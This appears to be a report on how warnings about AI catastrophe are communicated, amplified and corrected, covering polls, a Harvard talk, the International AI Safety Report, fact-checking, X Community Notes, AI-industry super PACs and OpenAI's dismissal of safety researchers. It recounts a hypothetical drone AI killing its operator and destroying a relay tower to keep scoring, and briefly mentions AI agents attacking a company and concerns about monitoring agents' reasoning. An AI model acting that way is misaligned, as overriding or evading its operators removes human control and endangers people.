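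Polling after the alarm fits the test's ranking. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey in which 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Human extinction had the lowest share of any danger the article lists, but 33 percent still saw a high risk of it, so the public had hardly dismissed the idea.

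Senators from both parties took up the warning within days, which is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim that a popular movement built around catastrophic risk would be difficult or even counterproductive. However, politicians can respond to a news story before voters have done anything. Monthly counts of calls to legislators and of new members in campaign groups would show whether the public acted.

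Coxon's warning also had advantages over a line of text in a survey. He had given up his job and shares, a senior colleague agreed with him, and AI agents had recently attacked a real company. The foundation could show the same 18 messages to a new sample. If the extinction message ranks higher, events have probably changed what people respond to. If it still ranks last, the difference in September more likely came from the messenger or from the difference between paying attention and acting.

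### An hour at Harvard

The before-and-after survey at Harvard tested a longer message on a much more interested audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

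About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across the two surveys. They chose from seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, which makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

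Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour of discussion that included counterarguments left newcomers surer about a question on which experts disagree enormously, which is worrying for anyone who wants to convey uncertainty.

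The survey had no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Even before the talk, 93 percent of this self-selected audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The results suggest that a detailed argument can shift the views of interested people who are new to it, but they are weak evidence about people who would not have come to the talk.

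### The International AI Safety Report

A speaker can also describe uncertainty without giving a single overall probability, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) mostly does. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the report, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Governments commissioned the report series after the Bletchley Park summit, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

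The report separates risks by the kind of evidence behind them. It says there is robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cybersecurity problems. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments. Individual chapters have a section on evidence gaps, which covers what nobody has measured yet. The report also puts an asterisk on many references from AI companies, such as Microsoft's figures on how many people use AI.

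Its chapter on jobs explains why experts disagree. Some economists expect modest effects, while others think wages and employment could fall a great deal. Much of the difference comes from whether they think AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Because the chapter describes this disagreement instead of averaging the forecasts, readers can watch for evidence on each assumption.

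The report uses four OECD scenarios for the pace of progress, from stagnation to acceleration. It explains that progress could slow if data or energy runs short, or speed up if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Computer Weekly quotes its warning that AI's effects depend on "unpredictable technical breakthroughs, shifting economic conditions and varied institutional responses".

The *International AI Safety Report* is less precise about extinction-level danger. It defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and says current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. A legislator learns from this that experts disagree,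 but not whether their estimates range from 1 to 2 percent or from 1 to 50 percent. The report's executive summary also uses words such as "likely" and "plausible" without numbers, and readers will interpret them in different ways.

Careful statements can also go out of date quickly. The report covered evidence published before December 2025 and said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR had measured 3.1 hours. Anyone who quotes the report should therefore give the date of its evidence.

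### Rewriting "more than 10 percent"

Hubinger's own wording was clearer than many of the retellings, which dropped some of its limits. A researcher who shares his estimate could try to keep those limits together with the figure:

> I think there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill every human being by September 2036. I mean future systems that can improve themselves, not today's models, and I assume that companies keep developing AI at the present pace without new legal limits. This is a personal judgement based on how current models behave and on the lack of any proven method for controlling much more capable ones, not on past cases. Most of the 655 researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a lower figure, even though that question covered a hundred years and a wider range of disasters. Governments could require outside tests before companies train more powerful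 systems. If you want that, you could ask your representative to support it.

Only the speaker can supply some of this information. Hubinger did not say what he assumed governments would do, so a journalist could not add that condition. If his 10 percent already allows for new laws, the figure without them would be higher.

The sentence about other researchers needs care because the 2023 survey asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The comparison is still useful because someone who gives less than 10 percent to that broader outcome over a century can't consistently give more than 10 percent to extinction within a decade. Of the respondents, 59 percent gave less than 10 percent, so at most 41 percent could have agreed with Hubinger at the time. Some may have changed their minds since.

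The proposed response does not follow from the probability. A reader could agree that the risk is 10 percent and think outside tests would achieve nothing, or think the risk is 0.1 percent and still want the tests. Stating the probability and the response in separate sentences makes it easier to accept one and reject the other.

The rewrite is about 130 words long, too long for an ordinary post on X. If the speaker divides it into a thread, people will share the part with the number and leave the rest behind, as they did with Hubinger's remark about present models. Journalists will also cut it. The speaker can prepare for this by putting the most important limits next to the number:

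> My guess is that there is a more than 10% chance future AI will kill everyone by 2036 if nobody slows it down. Most researchers in a 2023 survey put the risk lower. I want outside tests before companies train anything more powerful.

This 40-word version fits in one post. It leaves out the basis for the estimate and how the survey question differs from the speaker's own. But anyone who quotes only its first sentence will still pass on the outcome, the date, the main condition and the fact that it is a guess.

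Even a small loss of appeal could greatly reduce a post's reach. In the earlier example, each view led to 0.999 more views, for a total of 100 million. If the longer wording made people 5 percent less likely to pass the post on, each view would lead to about 0.949 more, and the total would be about 2 million.

Suppose each view comes from a different person, and that 10 percent of the short claim's 100 million viewers understand it correctly, compared with 50 percent of the long claim's 2 million. The short claim would correctly inform 10 million people and the long one 1 million. But the short claim would also leave 90 million people with a wrong or incomplete idea, compared with 1 million for the long one. Which is better depends on how much harm the misunderstandings do and what the speaker is trying to achieve.

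### Informing, mobilising and reassuring

A message meant to inform people has worked if listeners can afterwards repeat the outcome, the date and the chance, and know that experts disagree, even if they are no more worried than before. The longer rewrite suits this aim, especially in an interview or a briefing. A central figure with a range is better than "some uncertainty", and any word such as "unlikely" should come with a number.

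To mobilise people, a message needs to describe a danger they recognise and give them something specific to do. In the message tests, appeals about jobs and children did better than others. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by such concerns will also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which might also catch more dangerous behaviour. They admit that legislators might stop at parental controls.

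This strategy can mislead supporters. If a campaigner mainly fears extinction but talks only about children, supporters may not know what they are helping to achieve, and they may be satisfied with a law that protects children but does nothing about extinction. The campaigner could avoid this by saying that the same safety tests would help protect children and prevent extinction. That might persuade fewer people, but they would know what they were supporting.

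Reassurances should have stated limits, just as warnings should. If an official says "AI is safe," people may feel deceived after the next incident. Hubinger's remark that the risk from present models is low is better because it specifies which systems he means. An official could add a date and explain what would change the assessment, such as a model that keeps working after its operators try to shut it down. The official should also say which risks the reassurance does not cover. A low chance of extinction from today's models does not reassure a hospital worried about AI-driven hacking, so staff there need to hear about that risk separately.

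## Corrections, disclosure and other ways to counter amplification

Even when a researcher words a warning carefully, reporters, platforms and their users decide how much of that wording reaches an audience. They can correct errors, teach people to spot misleading techniques, add context to posts, or question a speaker before publishing. Researchers have tested several of these measures on claims about politics and health, but hardly any on claims about AI.

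### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator when the operator forbade a strike. After more training taught it not to do that, he said, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

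The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published his account on 26 May. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*, few people noticed it until 31 May, when social media users began posting screenshots, many without mentioning that the drone was simulated. News outlets around the world covered the story the next day. Channel 4 reported that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

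The Air Force then told Insider that it had run no such simulation. On 2 June the society added a statement in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton had first exaggerated the story by presenting a hypothetical as a test, and some headlines then reported the test as a real death.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people saw the correction, so its reach can't be compared with the story's, and Sandboxx's statement that people mostly ignored it is an impression. The best evidence is SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023), which examined coverage in the Balkans, where dozens of outlets had run the story. Some added the Air Force's denial to their articles. Others, including Klix and Nova S, published the correction as a new article and left the old one unchanged, so anyone who followed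 a link to it still read the false version.

Dillard's *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) showed that Vice rewrote its headline. But a publisher can't update a screenshot, and Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found that people were still sharing Vice's original headline on Instagram after the correction.

The correction also covered only whether the test had taken place. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run such a test and did not need one to see that the result was plausible. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) rated the story false but included Hamilton's view that it could happen. Readers should therefore have stopped believing in the test and returned to their earlier view of the danger. Anyone who took "false" to mean that AI systems would not work around human restrictions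 would have been badly prepared for the incidents of 2026.

### Fact-checks and prebunking

Fact-checks work well on people who read them. In 2020 the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Reading a fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading the false claim made them less accurate by less than 0.07 points. Most of the improvements were still detectable more than two weeks later.

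The participants read the fact-checks because the researchers provided them. If only one in ten people who saw a false story also saw the fact-check, the average gain would be about 0.06 points, roughly enough to cancel the harm. The experiments did not cover warnings about AI, and fact-checking can help with only some of them. A fact-checker can establish whether the Air Force ran a simulation, or whether Evan Hubinger said "decade", but not whether his 10 percent estimate is right.

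Prebunking means warning people about a misleading claim or technique before they encounter it. The psychologist Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made 90-second videos that explained tricks such as emotionally manipulative language and false choices, and ran them as advertisements on YouTube. In a 2022 paper, they reported that viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising the tricks in a one-question test taken within a day of watching. The test did not measure whether viewers believed or shared fewer false stories.

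Some prebunking may only make people more suspicious of everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with online games that teach similar lessons and found that players became more likely to call any news false, including true news, but no better at telling true from false. This is a serious problem for AI warnings, because "It could kill us all" is emotional language whether or not it is accurate. A viewer trained to distrust such language would discount sound warnings as well as baseless ones. There seems to be no published trial of prebunking on forecasts of AI danger.

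### Crowd-written notes on X

On X, volunteers can propose a note that corrects a post or adds context, and other volunteers rate it. The software displays the note only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Suppose 90 raters come from one camp and 10 from another. If all 90 like a note and none of the 10 do, it has 90 percent approval, but a system that gives the two camps equal weight would score it at 50 percent. A note that 70 percent of each camp liked would score 70 percent. X's actual formula is more complicated, but it also rewards agreement across camps.

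This rule makes it hard for one side to misuse notes against the other, but it also blocks accurate notes on divisive subjects. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found this pattern in notes about four elections. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that a batch of 24,000 votes in Los Angeles contained none for the conservative challenger. One post making the claim got 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting it, but none of the notes reached consensus.

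Notes on AI might do better, because fear of AI crosses party lines and raters may not split into their usual camps. But a note about a forecast would often concern a claim nobody can verify.

Most notes never appear, and those that do tend to arrive late. Research by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported by Fortune (2025), found that more than 90 percent are never published, and that in 2025 the rest took 14 days on average to go live. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, used a different sample and found a median, rather than average, delay of just over 15 hours. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled got a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

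Researchers who tracked the spread of individual posts found that adding a note roughly halved later reposts and made authors 80 percent more likely to delete the post. But because so much sharing happened before notes appeared, they reduced the total spread of misleading posts by only 16 to 21 percent.

Coxon's first post shows how much a delay in adding a note matters. The post had 169 million views by 13 September, perhaps 100 million of them in the first 15 hours. If a note adding context had appeared after 15 hours and halved the remaining views, it would have prevented about 35 million, or 20 percent of the total. After 46 hours, the post already had more than 150 million views, so the same note would have prevented fewer than 10 million.

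Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves a note quoting the Air Force's denial, which a volunteer proposed for an X post about the drone. The volunteer submitted it at 05:28 GMT on 2 June, about four hours after the post appeared. The post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to about 01:30 that day. The archive does not record whether X ever displayed the note.

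AI could write notes faster. X now lets AI systems write them, and R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, 7.4 percent of the total. Raters found 18 percent of these helpful enough to display, more than double the rate for notes by people. The AI writers may have picked easier posts, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they write better notes. They would be an awkward choice for disputes about AI danger, since the companies that build them have a stake in the outcome.

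### What newsrooms can ask

A newsroom can act before a claim spreads. Gizmodo pointed out that the first drone reports didn't explain what kind of simulation had gone wrong, which AI program had run it, or whether it belonged to a government project. The Guardian contacted the Air Force and the Royal Aeronautical Society but published before getting a comment from either. Vice's article appeared on the evening of 1 June, and the denial was public by early the next morning. An editor who held the story overnight would have had the denial, but would have let rivals publish first.

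A reporter covering a forecast could ask what observations support the number, which outcome and period it covers, and what the speaker assumes governments will do. The article should keep those conditions next to the number, including in the headline where they fit. The BBC experiment with unemployment figures suggests that adding a range need not reduce readers' trust. But no newsroom appears to have tested such rules on AI stories, so their effect on what readers remember is unknown.

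Newsrooms can also disclose a source's finances, such as Coxon's remaining shares in OpenAI. This lets readers know about a motive, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested $20 if their incentive was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned. Listeners discounted the advice when the incentive was disclosed, but not enough, and their estimates rose from about $17 without disclosure to $18 with it.

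When a source discloses a stake in a claim, a reporter should treat that as a reason to check the claim with someone who has no stake in it.

### Counter-campaigns paid for by the industry

People who think a warning is exaggerated can also try to overwhelm it with opposing messages. The largest such effort is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It opposes AI rules that it thinks constrain innovation. Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, opposes it. The figures in the table come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

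| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Known funding | $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Money passed to groups that buy advertisements | $20 million to one aimed at Democrats, $20 million to one aimed at Republicans | $15.4 million to one aimed at Democrats, $7.9 million to one aimed at Republicans, $1 million to a bipartisan one |
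| Disclosure | Must report its donors and spending | Need not name its donors |

Public reporting doesn't always let voters trace political money. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. On the other side, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic forbids the use of its donation on elections. That restriction may have limited effect, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for its non-election work can spend more of its other donors' money on advertisements.

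Many of the advertisements never mention AI. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which used it in the 2024 elections. Such advertisements may change who writes the laws, but voters can't learn from them whether a warning about AI is exaggerated.

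Campaign spending may even draw attention to AI. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state AI bill. Bores lost, and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has a motive to say so, but Leading the Future did spend little on contested races in the general election, which is consistent with his claim.

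The industry's online campaign responded to alarm about AI by raising alarm about China. Build American AI, a nonprofit sister group of Leading the Future, funded a campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of Wired's investigation, quotes a suggested script in which the influencer has just learned that China might get her children's personal data. An earlier post in the campaign, by an influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers, was labeled as advertising but didn't name the sponsor until someone added the name later.

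The same network may have spread the alarm it complains about. The newsletter Obsolete describes an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, that linked Build American AI to two X accounts. One mocked "doomers", and the other posed as one, posting a picture of an assault rifle and claiming that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away. If the link is real, an industry group was inventing the kind of extremist its allies blame for violence. OpenAI denies funding Build American AI or Leading the Future.

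The evidence about other campaigns is less conclusive. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, also from the Midas Project, used tracking links to identify more than 80 influencers whom a marketing firm had probably paid to promote articles about AI. Most of their posts had no advertising label, and only three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. The links identify the firm but not who hired it. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) accordingly treats the payments as alleged.

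Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, examined Acutus, a site that had attacked critics of the AI industry. An AI detector classified 69 percent of its 94 articles as entirely AI-written. Johnston inferred from shared business contacts that the site was connected to Leading the Future. The group said that a contractor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had since ended the contract.

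None of these investigations measured whether the campaigns changed anyone's beliefs about AI. Safety groups also pay creators, so a viewer may see frightening videos about both superintelligence and China without learning how likely either danger is.

### The danger of damping a true warning

Any measure that weakens false alarms may also weaken true ones, and with AI nobody can reliably tell them apart in advance. Suppose 100 alarming claims are circulating, of which 80 are exaggerated and 20 are accurate, and a measure stops 72 of the exaggerated claims and 4 of the accurate ones. The measure makes things worse overall if losing an accurate warning does more than 18 times as much harm as stopping an exaggerated one does good. Someone who thinks a missed warning could lead to extinction will put that ratio far above 18.

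Platforms have made the mistake of treating an open question as settled. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, when the US government ordered a new inquiry into the virus's origin.

The objection is strongest against removing or hiding posts, and against prebunking that makes readers generally suspicious. It is weaker against a correction that leaves the original visible and addresses only a checkable error. Correcting a post with "The Air Force ran no such test" does not discredit a sound argument that AI might resist its operators, but labeling it "AI takeover: false" would. Even narrow corrections can mislead if checkers apply them only to alarming claims, because readers would then see only that side's errors.

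### OpenAI's dismissals

A warning can also weaken before anyone outside a company hears it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which says the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed and denies that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns or speaking out. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give a more specific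 reason.

The researchers think the stated reason was a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied sharing intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with executives and board members.

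Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI dismissed the researchers without the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers' public statements don't settle the question. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post Balesni wrote while still at OpenAI that put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent, and another in which Korbak said he was glad to be allowed to criticise the company. OpenAI may have dismissed them because of these posts, or the posts may show that it had tolerated open criticism.

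Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals could lead other employees to avoid outside evaluators altogether, because they may not know which rule the three broke. Suppose five employees know about a dangerous flaw and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 41 percent. If fear halves each employee's chance of reporting, that figure falls to 23 percent.

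The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 protect safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act on it. Staff who post on X or talk to an outside evaluator don't get the same protection. One reason for this limit is that companies hold some information that would be dangerous to publish, such as details of unrepaired security flaws. A confidential report also lets an official check a warning before millions of people see it. But the protection is of little use if officials lack the expertise to assess the report, or if employees can't tell whether a concern is serious enough to qualify.

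### A test for any measure

One test of all these measures is whether they treat exaggerated reassurance the same way as exaggerated alarm. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate and his remark about present models could be distorted in either direction. The headline "Anthropic scientist sees 10 percent risk from today's chatbots" would exaggerate the danger, and "Anthropic scientist says AI risk is low" would exaggerate the safety. Neither correctly states which systems he meant, so a fair rule should apply to both.

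| Measure | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Fact-checks | Do checkers examine "AI can't do this" as readily as "AI did this"? |
| Prebunking | Do the lessons include false comfort, such as the claim that every past panic was wrong? |
| Notes on X | Do equally misleading alarms and reassurances get notes equally often and equally fast? |
| Newsroom rules | Do reporters ask an optimistic executive for evidence and shareholdings too? |
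| Rules on paid posts | Must both the industry and safety campaigners name their sponsors? |
| Protection for staff | Could an employee safely report that the company is exaggerating a danger? |

A fair system flags the same share of exaggerated alarms as of exaggerated reassurances, even if the totals differ. If 300 exaggerated alarms and 100 exaggerated reassurances are circulating, and the system catches one in ten, it will flag 30 alarms and 10 reassurances.

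A researcher testing whether a measure treats exaggerated alarms and exaggerated reassurances equally should also check that it leaves accurate alarms and accurate reassurances alone, because a system could treat both sides equally by suppressing everything. To study the notes attached to posts on X, coders could collect posts of all four kinds without knowing which had received notes. If 12 percent of the exaggerated alarms had notes but only 6 percent of the exaggerated reassurances did, about 350 posts of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.
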